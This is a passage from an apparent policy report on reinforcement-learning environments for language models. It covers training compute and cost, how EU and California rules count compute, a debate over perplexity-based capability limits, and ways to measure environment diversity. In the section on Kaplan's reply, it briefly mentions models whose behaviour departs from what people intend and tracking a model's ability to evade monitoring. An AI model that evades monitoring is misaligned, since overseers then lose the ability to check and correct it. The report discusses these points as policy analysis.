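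Better tasks could raise the total by making rollouts longer. However, a confusing prompt or a broken tool might also lengthen them, so a higher total is not evidence of better tasks. In the equal-compute experiments of He and colleagues, by contrast, the total barely changed while the number of environments grew 32-fold.

### Where the money went

Xiaomi put the cost of the run at about $2.6 million. Rollouts took 43.8% (roughly $1.15 million), training 43.5% (roughly $1.14 million) and grading 12.7% (roughly $330,000). Grading uses compute because some of the graders are language models. If a dollar bought as many operations in grading as in rollouts, grading would add 7–9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to each step.

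These shares differ from the shares of FLOP. Training takes three times as many operations as rollouts by the 2N and 6N rules, yet the two cost almost the same. One reason is that a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. Another is that the cost of rollouts presumably includes discarded rollouts.

Epoch AI uses this formula to convert FLOP to dollars:

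cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves. Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Using Epoch AI's figure of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for an Nvidia H800 chip and an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, pretraining MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have cost $12 million to $28 million. The reinforcement learning therefore cost between a tenth and a fifth as much as pretraining, although it took less than 0.5% as many operations.

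Utilisation that low does not fully explain the gap, because at Epoch AI's rates the reinforcement learning would have cost at most about $400,000. Attention and discarded rollouts account for some of the difference. Xiaomi also had to restart the run after hardware and network failures, and may have paid more than $2 an hour or used different chips. A regulator who saw only the FLOP total would greatly underestimate how much Xiaomi invested in this stage.

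The dollar figure also leaves out the cost of building the environments. By the earlier illustrative estimate, a run of this length needs about 23,500 distinct tasks. Fu and colleagues paid $163 for each coding environment they kept. At that price, the tasks would cost $3.8 million, more than all the compute in the run. Xiaomi's own cost per task could be much lower or higher, but the environments may well have been more expensive than the compute.

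### Work outside the total

Compute counts leave out the work people do to build environments. Xiaomi built some of its coding tasks from requests its employees had made in their daily work and bought others from data vendors. An engineer may also spend a week correcting a grader that rewards the wrong behaviour.

The compute that models use to build and check environments also falls outside the training run. For example, Xiaomi ran four trial attempts at each of the 3,000 coding tasks it released. Those 12,000 attempts are nearly half as many as the rollouts in one training step. A developer could count these operations, but it is unclear how many to assign to any one model, since later models can reuse the same tasks without new construction.

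The simulated software usually runs on ordinary processors, separate from the chips that run the model. Compiling a program or searching a database takes few floating-point operations, so a FLOP total would mostly leave out this work even if it covered those processors. If each of the 25,000 rollouts in a step occupied four processor cores for an hour, at 10 billion operations of any kind per core per second, the total would be 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 0.4% of the FLOP in the step.

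This work takes few operations, but it can still delay training. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe ARL-Tangram, a system that schedules the outside resources agents use during training. ARL-Tangram, which Xiaomi has used for its MiMo models, made training steps up to 1.5 times faster and cut the outside resources needed by up to 71.2%. A developer with such a system can run larger or more complicated environments for the same money without changing the number of operations per token.

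A developer can also transfer skills that one model learned in environments to another model that has never acted in them. Xiaomi trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, to imitate material that MiMo models generated in coding, office work, design and cybersecurity. The material came to 77.4 billion tokens, so the training took about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly as much as four steps of the main run.

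| Test | Original model | After imitation | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |

On three of the five tests, imitation produced most of the improvement. Those gains depended partly on the environments the larger models had trained in and the compute used to train those models. The student's count of 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP includes neither. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the environments, because the larger models had also learned more in pretraining. Xiaomi's own test probably overstates how widely the skill applies, since its tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

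Generating the material also took compute. Processing all 77.4 billion tokens once with MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have taken about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than training the student on them. Anyone applying a legal threshold would need to decide whether to add this compute to the student's total.

### What the EU counts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.

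The total is cumulative. According to an explanatory recital to the Act, it includes all computation used for methods meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is not among the recital's examples, but it plainly meets the description. The rollouts should also count, either as part of reinforcement learning or as generated data. For the student model, the recital covers the computation used to generate its training material but does not mention the computation used to train the teacher.

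Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which follow the same principle, providers count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They may choose how to estimate the total as long as they expect the estimate to be within 30% of the true value. For a total of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that margin is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 60 times the compute in Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning run.

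Pretraining alone brought MiMo-V2.6-Pro to about 76% of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Mid-training, an intermediate stage that used example rollouts and long documents, added more compute, but Xiaomi does not give a token count for it. Not counting mid-training, Xiaomi would need about 2,400 more steps of reinforcement learning to reach the threshold, or 80 runs of the length it reported. It could replace all its environments many times before then.

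Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights are public, a third is at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company with an excellent private collection of environments could train the model on them for another 30 steps using less than 2% of that amount.

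The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's compute threshold, based on criteria that include the quality or size of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. Officials could reasonably consider unusually good environments under data quality. The EU's AI Office can also request the technical documentation that providers must keep about the training process and the origin of the data. Officials can therefore ask about environments, but no rule specifies when they should, and the answers would not normally become public.

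The public gets a separate summary of training data. The Commission's template, also from July 2025, covers every stage of training, including post-training. It has sections for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and providers have to name the models that generated synthetic data. A summary for Xiaomi's student model would therefore show that it learned from MiMo.

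The template fits environments poorly because it treats training material as a collection of content. A developer might list the files inside an environment and describe its rollouts as synthetic data, but the form has no field for the number of environments or tasks used, how their graders worked, or how closely they resembled real software. A laboratory that bought 500 excellent tasks and one that generated 500 defective ones could fill in most of the form in much the same way.

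### What California counts

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU Act, it names reinforcement learning explicitly. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data generation, so it is unclear whether a developer must count the compute another model used to produce training data.

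The definition covers integer as well as floating-point operations. Read broadly, it might include some of the work ordinary processors do when running simulated software, but the earlier estimate suggests this would hardly affect the total. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is far below this threshold, since its pretraining took less than a thirteenth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

SB 53 requires developers above the threshold to publish a report when they release a new model, including information such as its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. The law does not require any of these developers to describe their environments or publish the compute total.

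| Rule | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | Compute counts, though not named | Compute to generate it counts | Not counted |
| EU training-data summary | Covered as a stage of training | Reported, with the models that generated it | No specific field |
| California's SB 53 | Compute counts and is named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. A revised definition could in principle include criteria other than compute.

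### A limit based on prediction instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed another measure for comparing developers' models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to inform shared safety standards. It is a different way of expressing the pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

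The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as a random guess among eight options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Under the plan, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on 30 November for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

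Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it reflects improvements in data and training methods. If a laboratory reaches the same loss with half the compute, its FLOP total falls but its model's perplexity does not change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who prefers it to compute for this reason.

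Perplexity, however, is even less informative about environments than a FLOP total. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect that stage, whereas a cumulative FLOP total at least includes the rollouts and updates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, made this objection in a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

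凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's main examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall capability index that Anthropic calculates. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

These comparisons show that pretraining loss does not capture a large part of what makes a finished model capable. They are weaker evidence about environments, for two reasons. First, o1 and o3 reason at length before answering and the other two models do not, so some of the difference comes from extra computation at the time of use. Second, much of o1's training was on mathematics and coding problems, which need little or no simulated software.

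Kaplan's second objection is that a laboratory could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The third is that if a limit applies only to pretraining, laboratories will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models whose behaviour departs from what people intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds from the same reply that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

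According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If that is right, a limit on pretraining would increase demand for environments when even a leading laboratory has trouble keeping them sound. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Kaplan's admission about Anthropic's own environments does not obviously benefit the company, which makes the argument more credible.

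How strong the third objection is depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve a model whose pretraining has stopped improving. Pachocki regards most other methods as ways of using intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On that view, a limit on how far loss can fall would eventually limit the finished model too, and better environments would only bring it closer to its ceiling. The results of Khatri and colleagues give this some support, since a larger model reached a higher ceiling with the same kind of training. But the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that a model can improve a lot before it reaches such a ceiling.

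Regulators could weaken the incentive by limiting reinforcement-learning compute as well. But a laboratory would then have more reason to pay for better tasks and graders, which the limit would not cover, so that each rollout improved the model more. Kaplan instead recommends tracking the finished model's loss, its overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

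## How the environment input could be measured

Reporting environments alongside compute requires a common unit, which developers do not have. DeepSeek has reported using fewer than two thousand environments to train a model and MiniMax has reported using hundreds of thousands, but much of the gap comes from what each company counts as an environment.

### One word for several units

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. The prompt count covers all of the model's agentic training, including 50,275 search tasks and 24,667 coding tasks. The environment count includes only the synthetic environments, such as the trip planner, which account for 4,417 tasks. But each coding task also runs in its own repository state, with its own packages and tests. Counting each of these as an environment would raise the total from 1,827 to about 26,500 with no change to the training.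 Environments for the search tasks are harder to count, because the live web could be counted as one environment or millions.

When MiniMax announced M2.5, it reported "hundreds of thousands" of environments, more than 200,000 of them for coding. In a post about its Forge training system, it reported over a hundred thousand "scaffolds and environments", and once used the two words as synonyms. The post also mentions hundreds of types of scaffold, or harness. If each pairing of a harness with a repository counted as a separate environment, 300 harnesses and 400 repositories would make 120,000 environments. MiniMax does not say whether it counted pairings.

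Xiaomi has used "task" and "environment" interchangeably for code. For one earlier model, it listed 120,000 code tasks and plotted progress against about 120,000 environments. For general office work in MiMo-V2.6, it reports "thousands of environments", but each of these is a whole workspace with files, databases and software.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained with reinforcement learning, uses a much larger unit. It lists 147 environments containing 2.2 million tasks, of which training used 30,509, or 1.4%. One of the 147 is SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,400 software repair issues from 11 repositories. When He and colleagues trained on the same collection, they made 128 environments from it by varying the tools and test programs. SWE-Gym therefore contains 1, 11, 128 or 2,400 environments, depending on the counting rule.

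Older branches of reinforcement learning use "environment" in other senses too. For *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) gathered 146 public software libraries with about 15,000 environments, mostly games and control problems, and trained a model on about 3,000 of them. One library contains 135 environments, while another, for the puzzle game 2048, contains one. Kulak warns that the number of environments alone does not necessarily indicate variety, because some libraries hold many closely related tasks.

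In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026), "parallel environments" are copies of a simulator that run at the same time. In a two-dimensional physics game, agents with standard settings stopped improving after fewer than ten billion steps, but with over a million copies they kept improving up to a trillion. The extra copies helped because each update drew on more attempts, so adding copies is more like enlarging the batch than widening the range of environments.

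A collection can also be much larger than the part a developer uses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, started from the 1,000 AWM environments and their 10,000 tasks. Only about 2,000 tasks remained after two filters, one of which removed tasks that the model always or never solved. That filter would have kept a different set for a stronger model, so the number of usable tasks depends on the model as well as the collection.

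| Source | Published count | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 environments | Synthetic database with its tools |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 24,667 code tasks | One issue in one repository state |
| MiniMax, M2.5 announcement | "Hundreds of thousands" | Not defined |
| MiniMax, Forge post | Over 100,000 | Harnesses and environments together |
| Xiaomi, earlier model | 120,000 code tasks | One coding problem with its machine |
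| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6 | "Thousands", for office work only | Workspace with files, data and software |
| *Avalon-M1* | 147 environments | Whole collection or simulator |
| *Rufus-Air* | 1,000 environments, about 2,000 usable tasks | Synthetic service with its tools |
| Kulak | 15,000 environments, about 3,000 used | Game or control problem, including variants |
| Beukman and colleagues | Over 1 million | Running copy of one simulator |

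The leading US laboratories disclose less. Anthropic has reportedly mentioned thousands of environments without saying what counts as one, and OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish a count for their flagship models. NVIDIA, by contrast, released training data and reinforcement-learning environments along with its 550-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Ultra, so outsiders can count the environments by whatever rule they prefer.

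### Removing copies from the count

Anyone with access to the files can check a raw count of environments, but a developer can inflate it just as easily. *Tev* (2026) describes a generator of long computing tasks in which a new random seed changes the names, values, layouts and planted faults, so no two environments have the same files. A developer could produce a million environments this way, and a search for identical copies would find none. However, He and colleagues found that changing only the content taught their models almost nothing new.

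Their solution was a structural signature. Software records four features of each environment and converts them into a hash, a short code that matches only if the features match:

- the tools and the types of input they accept
- the layout of the stored data
- the effect of each action and the form of the output, including errors
- the interface of the grader

Environments with the same signature count as one. Of the 256 that remained in the mathematics experiments, 94 differed in their tools, 88 had matching tools but different data layouts, and 74 differed only in how actions behaved. Removing duplicates reduced the software repair environments from 1,024 to 128, the website environments from 768 to 96, and the app environments from 1,792 to 224. Exactly one in eight remained in every case. The team probably chose the final sizes in advance, so this ratio is a poor guide to how common duplicates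 are elsewhere.

In principle, a developer could publish a list of signatures without revealing the environments. If two developers computed their signatures with the same software, they could compare lists to find environments they had both bought from the same seller. An auditor would still need to recompute a sample, since a developer could make up the signatures.

Signatures are also easy to game. Adding one optional setting to a tool creates a new signature, so the environment counts as much as one with entirely different tools. Measures of how much environments differ are harder to inflate. In the mathematics pool, pairs of environments shared an average of 39% of their combined tools. He and colleagues also ran the same sequences of three tool calls in different environments, and about a third of the sequences produced a different type of output. An auditor could repeat this test without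 reading the code.

Another option is to turn the distances into an effective number of environments. The Vendi score does this by giving each pair of n environments a similarity from 0 to 1 and arranging the similarities in a matrix. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that matrix after division by n, then

effective number = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Two identical environments score 1, two with nothing in common score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. In *SPADE*, Liu and colleagues used the score to check whether their model began to repeat itself as it wrote new environments. The score stayed level for 400 training steps, but it collapsed in versions without the documents that the model drew on for ideas. Over the same 400 steps, the share of environments at a suitable difficulty rose from 16% to 31%, which the score did not reflect.

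The number of tasks depends just as much on the counting rule. He et al. applied several rules to the same 10,240 tasks. Three people also judged whether the tasks in each of 500 pairs required different skills or ways of using the tools.

| Tasks count as the same if they have | Distinct tasks | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| No rule: every task counts | 10,240 | 68.0% |
| Similar wording | 8,460 | 80.4% |
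| Graders with the same structure | 6,980 | 84.6% |
| Solutions with the same pattern of tool calls | 6,120 | 87.2% |

The rule based on solutions agreed best with human judgments, but it requires a reference solution for every task. The rule based on wording takes less work, but its cut-off is arbitrary. Depending on the cut-off, it counted between 5,380 and 9,820 tasks.

Surface differences can also hide repetition. *R-Diverse* (2026) examined an existing method that trains a model on questions it writes itself. A language model judged 71% of new questions to be duplicates of earlier ones, rising to 84% as training continued. Comparing code can also miss repetition. Wang and colleagues checked all 1,000 AWM environments and found no functions with closely matching structure in different environments. This rules out crude copying, but two shop environments with unrelated code may still require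 an agent to take the same steps.

### Counting worlds

A developer could instead report how many different repositories, apps, sites and datasets its environments come from. Results from He and colleagues suggest that this number matters more than the number of structures. A developer with four repositories and 16 structures in each would have to triple the structures to gain as much as it would by doubling the repositories.

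For mined environments, the number of source repositories is fairly easy to check, because public repositories have names and histories. It can also be much smaller than the number of environments, since Fu and colleagues' mined environments averaged about 3.5 per repository. DeepSeek's table of tasks has no column for repositories, so its 24,667 coding tasks could come from a few hundred repositories or many thousands.

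Copies also complicate the count. Programmers often fork a repository, which means making their own copy, and then change a few files. A count could treat each family of forks as one world, but someone must decide how much change makes a new one. Synthetic worlds are harder to judge because a model can fill a thousand databases with invented shops that all handle orders and refunds the same way, and none has a public original for comparison.

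Kulak limited the influence of large libraries by using at most 250 environments from each. A reporting rule could include a similar cap, so that one productive generator could not dominate the total. The cap would be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could evade it by splitting a generator into several.

### Measuring what a collection covers

Coverage is the share of some list that a collection includes. *Tev* requires every pair of design options to occur together in at least one environment. Suppose half the environments in a collection use a database and have short tasks, and the other half use spreadsheets and have long tasks. Each option appears equally often, but an agent never practises long database tasks. The pair rule would detect this gap, and anyone with a table of the options used in each environment could apply it.

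The rule sets a minimum and cannot rank large collections. A collection needs at least 32 environments to include every pair of options in He and colleagues' generator, because the two largest features have 8 and 4 options. The team's 48-environment set met the rule but did worse than its 256-environment set. The developer also chooses the list. *Tev* covers seven areas of computing and mathematics, so a perfect score there does not measure anything about legal or office work.

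Ability coverage, the share of a list of abilities that a developer's environments exercise, is closer to what the developer wants to know. A developer could report its coverage of a list such as the 72 abilities Zhu and colleagues used to choose a training set. They got better models when they chose by abilities than by descriptions or code.

The score again reaches its maximum early. Thirty of Zhu and colleagues' 200 environments covered every ability on the list, so the other 170 would add nothing to the score. The list also came from the collection being scored. If developers made their lists this way, one with only grid puzzles could cover every ability on its own list. A common list would need updating as agents took on new kinds of work.

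Checking the score takes more compute than checking a signature. Zhu and colleagues' method takes 8,000 rollouts for the whole collection, and the result depends on which model labels them. A model other than GPT-5 might divide the same behaviour into 50 or 100 abilities. A developer could also raise its score easily by adding one environment for each missing ability, even if the graders were faulty.

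### Spending and expert hours

Spending is easier to audit because developers have invoices from sellers, payroll records and bills for the models that write environments, and accountants know how to check all three. A single spending figure could also cover coding, office work and medicine without anyone having to decide what counts as an environment.

But prices differ enormously. At the prices given earlier, $10 million would buy about 33 detailed copies of products like Slack, 500 copies of ordinary websites, or 61,000 mined coding environments. An AWM environment costs about $4.10 to generate, according to an estimate by He and colleagues, so the same budget would buy 2.4 million. The price varies even for this one generator, as Wang and colleagues paid about 57 cents per environment to use GPT-5.

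Spending also reflects the terms of a sale, since a developer that pays four times the normal price for exclusive use gets the same software. As models get better at building environments, a developer can spend less each year and still get more environments, so falling spending would not show that the input had shrunk.

Spending on environments can matter even when it is small relative to compute. He and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours and $2,800 in fees to generate tasks, environments and rollouts. At their rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour, this comes to roughly $11,600, or about 8% of the roughly $152,500 of compute used in the experiments themselves. The way the team divided its budgets still changed results by several points.

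Counting expert hours would distinguish human judgement from automated generation, but the hours are hard to compare. An hour spent designing a grader for a financial model may be worth far more than an hour spent labelling screenshots. A contractor who secretly uses a language model may also report hours of expert work that no expert did. Few developers publish these hours. MiniMax did not say how many professionals helped with M2.5 or how long they worked.

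Spending and hours are therefore most useful as warning signs. A tenfold increase in either within a year would be a good reason to ask what a developer had bought, though no one could tell from the amount alone how much its models would gain.

### Testing what carries over

A more direct measure is how much a model improves in held-out environments. *Rufus-Air* reports that training on its 2,000 usable tasks raised success by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and by 9.8 points on a retail customer-service test. These gains are more informative about the collection than the number of environments in it, which is 1,000. But the baseline is the same model before this stage of training, so the gains include the effect of the extra compute, and training on other tasks might have produced some of them.

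The test environments must be new to the model. Kulak's model matched specialist agents in about 1,000 environments, but it had learned from recorded rollouts in those same environments. Kulak leaves open whether it learned general strategies or only habits that suit each environment. The software must be new as well as the tasks, since a model may have memorised a site's layout.

An independent evaluator could test models on a private set of environments. Developers would not have to reveal their own environments, so this method is more practical than most of the others for secretive laboratories. However, a developer that knows roughly what the test contains can buy similar environments and raise its score without improving much elsewhere, so the evaluator would have to replace the test regularly.

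Held-out scores also depend on everything else about the model, not only the environments. To attribute a gain to the environments, the evaluator needs a comparison run with the same starting model, training method and compute but different environments.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Even a well-controlled gain is a number of percentage points on one test, which nobody can add to a FLOP count. Compute-equivalent gain converts it into a multiple of compute:

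1. Train a model in the new environments with an amount of compute C, and record its score on a held-out test.
2. Train the same starting model in the old environments with several amounts of compute, and fit a curve to the scores.
3. Find the compute at which the old environments would reach the new score, and divide it by C.

If the old environments need three times as much compute, the gain is 3. If the new environments are worse, it is below 1.

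As an example, the table gives the results of He and colleagues' three budget plans at their largest budget: the plan fitted to the scaling laws, the even plan that favored no kind of data, and the rollout-heavy plan.

| Plan | Success rate | Published comparison with the fitted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 51.3% | – |
| Even | 47.3% | Would need about 1.4 times the budget to reach 51.3% |
| Rollout-heavy | 42.9% | The fitted plan reaches 42.9% with about 0.6 of the budget |

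He et al. summarise this as a gain of 1.4 to 1.7, but the two ends of the range measure different things. The weaker plan needs 1.4 times its compute to match the better one, as in the steps above. The 1.7 comes from the better plan needing only 0.6 of its compute to match the weaker one, since 1 / 0.6 is about 1.7.

The two questions have the same answer only if both plans improve equally fast as compute grows. Suppose the plans differ by g percentage points, and a plan gains b points each time its compute doubles. The matching factor is then

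factor = 2^(g / b)

To find how much budget the rollout-heavy plan would need to catch up, b must be that plan's own rate of improvement, which can be roughly estimated from the published figures. The fitted plan gained 8.4 points between 0.6 of the budget and the full budget, which is 0.74 doublings, so it gained about 11.4 points per doubling. At that rate, it would have scored about 17% with an eighth of the budget, where all three plans were within about a point of each other. The rollout-heavy plan therefore gained about 26 points over the next three doublings, or 8.6 per doubling. It would need 2^(8.4 / 8.6), or about two, times the budget to reach the fitted plan's 51.3%.

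The estimate assumes that success rises by a constant amount with each doubling, which cannot hold for long. The same method gives 1.3 for the even plan, close to the published 1.4. For the rollout-heavy plan, the gain is about 1.7 or about 2, depending on the direction of the comparison, so anyone who reports such a factor should say which direction they used.

None of these figures measures the gain from environments alone, since the plans could also differ in other ways. The experiment by He and colleagues, which replaced one repository with eight at equal compute, better isolates that gain. Converting its result into a factor would require training with the single repository at several larger compute budgets.

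### Why the factor changes

The gain depends heavily on the test. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training on SearchQA prepared models much better for the online shop than training on BabyAI did, but less well for the crafting test. Replacing BabyAI with SearchQA would therefore give a gain well above 1 on the online shop and probably below 1 on the crafting test. *Rufus-Air* similarly found large improvements in tool use but little change in mathematics and general knowledge. A developer could make any collection of environments look good by choosing a test similar to it.

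The gain also depends on scale. At He and colleagues' smaller budgets, the plans differed by only about a point. If doubling compute added around ten points there too, the gain was a factor of no more than about 1.1, compared with 1.7 at the largest budget. The gain may continue to grow with scale, or it may level off as both collections run out of useful variety. A measurement on a small model could therefore badly understate or overstate the gain for a frontier model.

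The evaluator also has to decide how the old environments may use extra compute. In He and colleagues' preliminary runs, going from 64 to 128 environments raised success by 2.3 points. Raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 16 added 0.4 points, and going from 16 to 32 added 0.2. If each further doubling added half as much as the last, unlimited rollouts would add 0.8 points in total. More rollouts could therefore never match the extra environments, and the gain would have no finite value. Allowing longer training or a larger model instead might produce a finite factor, such as 2 or 3.

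Small errors in the scores become large errors in the factor. The four-point difference between the fitted and even plans has a margin of error of roughly two points. If each doubling of compute adds about eight points, as the published factor implies, the factor of 1.4 could be from about 1.2 to 1.7. The uncertainty is greater near the top of a test, where scores barely rise and a one-point difference can correspond to a large multiple of compute.

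A dishonest or careless developer could exaggerate the gain by training badly on the old environments. He et al. guarded against one form of this by choosing their training settings once and using them for every run. Comparing against a deliberately weak collection of environments would be just as misleading. The fairest baseline is probably the collection used to train the developer's previous model, but only the developer has access to it.

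The experiment is affordable for small models but expensive for large ones. The budget comparisons and final test by He and colleagues took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $12,500 at their rate. Xiaomi's run cost $2.6 million. For a run of that size in new environments, training in the old ones at half, equal and double the compute would add $9.1 million.

A cheaper version would train a standard small model in a random sample of a developer's environments and compare it with the same model trained on a public collection. Outsiders could already do this with the environments that NVIDIA and Xiaomi have released. For closed collections, an auditor could run the training on the developer's own computers and publish only the factor. However, a small model would fail every attempt at the hardest tasks and learn nothing from them, so the test would undervalue environments built for frontier models.

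## Whether new environments can make a small training run a large step

Outsiders cannot run the controlled comparisons that would show how much a frontier developer's environments contribute. The nearest substitute is a series of releases that share a base model but differ in their training tasks, and MiniMax's M2 series is the best published example. Its later versions improved a lot at some kinds of work and hardly at all at others.

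### From M2.5 to M2.7

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a single base model for all the releases. It has 229.9 billion parameters, with 9.8 billion active for each token, and MiniMax pretrained it on 29.2 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. MiniMax attributes most of the models' practical ability to later training, which it kept developing from M2 to M2.5 and M2.7. The table gives ten of the 23 tests on which MiniMax compared M2.5 and M2.7.

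| Test | Kind of work | Made by | M2.5 | M2.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Modeling Pro | Financial models in spreadsheets | MiniMax | 33.8 | 57.0 | +23.2 |
| MLE Bench Lite | Machine-learning competitions | Others | 51.5 | 66.6 | +15.1 |
| GDPval-AA | Reports, slides and other office work | Others | 35.0 | 50.0 | +15.0 |
| RISE | Multi-step web research | MiniMax | 50.2 | 64.3 | +14.1 |
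| MEWC v2 | Hard Excel problems | MiniMax | 49.8 | 63.3 | +13.5 |
| NL2Repo | Building a repository from a description | MiniMax | 26.6 | 39.8 | +13.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | Others | 51.7 | 57.0 | +5.3 |
| BrowseComp | Web search | Others | 76.3 | 77.8 | +1.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing existing repositories | Others | 55.4 | 56.2 | +0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | Others | 85.2 | 81.8 | −3.4 |

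MiniMax credits the rise on NL2Repo to new training data on building complete applications. It also says that scores over the whole series rose fastest where it had added new families of tasks. The timing of the gains fits this explanation. The changes from M2 to M2.5 in the next table are MiniMax's totals for the series minus the later gains.

| Test | M2 to M2.5 | M2.5 to M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | +32.3 | +1.5 |
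| Toolathlon (varied tool use) | +19.5 | +8.0 |
| MLE Bench Lite | +11.5 | +15.1 |
| GDPval-AA | +1.0 | +15.0 |

Web search improved almost entirely in the first step and office work almost entirely in the second. More training on the same mix of tasks would probably have raised the scores more evenly. However, M2.5 was already fairly close to the best models on BrowseComp, which left less room for a second large gain. M2's BrowseComp score also came from a separate evaluation.

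MiniMax does not report how much compute it used for reinforcement learning. If the added training for M2.7 covered as many tokens as Xiaomi's 30-step run, it took 6–9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.4–0.5% of the pretraining compute. Ten times as much would still be only about 5%. The true amount could be larger, but the extra compute may well have been a tiny share of the total.

The environments were only one part of a training process that MiniMax developed throughout the series, and it does not say exactly what changed between M2.5 and M2.7. Several other parts could have contributed:

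- Stronger "teacher" models produced many of the office and search rollouts that the M2 models learned to imitate. Some of the skill therefore came from the training of those other models.
- MiniMax adjusted the mixture of reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks from stage to stage, along with their difficulty and length.
- The reward included points for good intermediate steps and for finishing quickly, as well as for the result.
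- M2.7 helped with its own development by reading logs, fixing code and changing settings. MiniMax estimates that it took over 30–50% of the team's daily work on training runs.

MiniMax mentions this last development when explaining the gain on MLE Bench Lite. In that test, M2.7 worked on 22 competitions for 24 hours at a time, kept notes and criticised its own attempts.

The choice of tests also affects how large the step looks. The average gain was 11.2 points on the seven tests MiniMax made itself and 5.4 on the other 16. MiniMax's own tests probably resemble its training tasks, since the company knows best which skills it tried to teach. Even the GDPval-AA result isn't fully independent, because MiniMax started its collection of office tasks from a selection of GDPval tasks.

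M2.7 was also catching up with other companies' models. On each of the six tests where it beat M2.5 by more than 13 points, M2.5 had trailed the best competitor by at least 18 points, and M2.7 still trailed it. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where M2.5 was 23 points behind, M2.7 improved by only five.

The comparison therefore makes it plausible that new tasks and a little compute can raise a particular skill by 13 to 23 points. It does not show how much of the rise came from the environments, or that the same method would make a model better than the current frontier models.

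None of the models discussed earlier provides a cleaner second case. Xiaomi's model gained 14 points on a programming test within a single run, with no comparison between an old and a new collection of environments. DeepSeek trained its models with and without synthetic environments in separate runs, and much of the training of OpenAI's o1 needed little simulated software.

### A bottleneck or part of the trend

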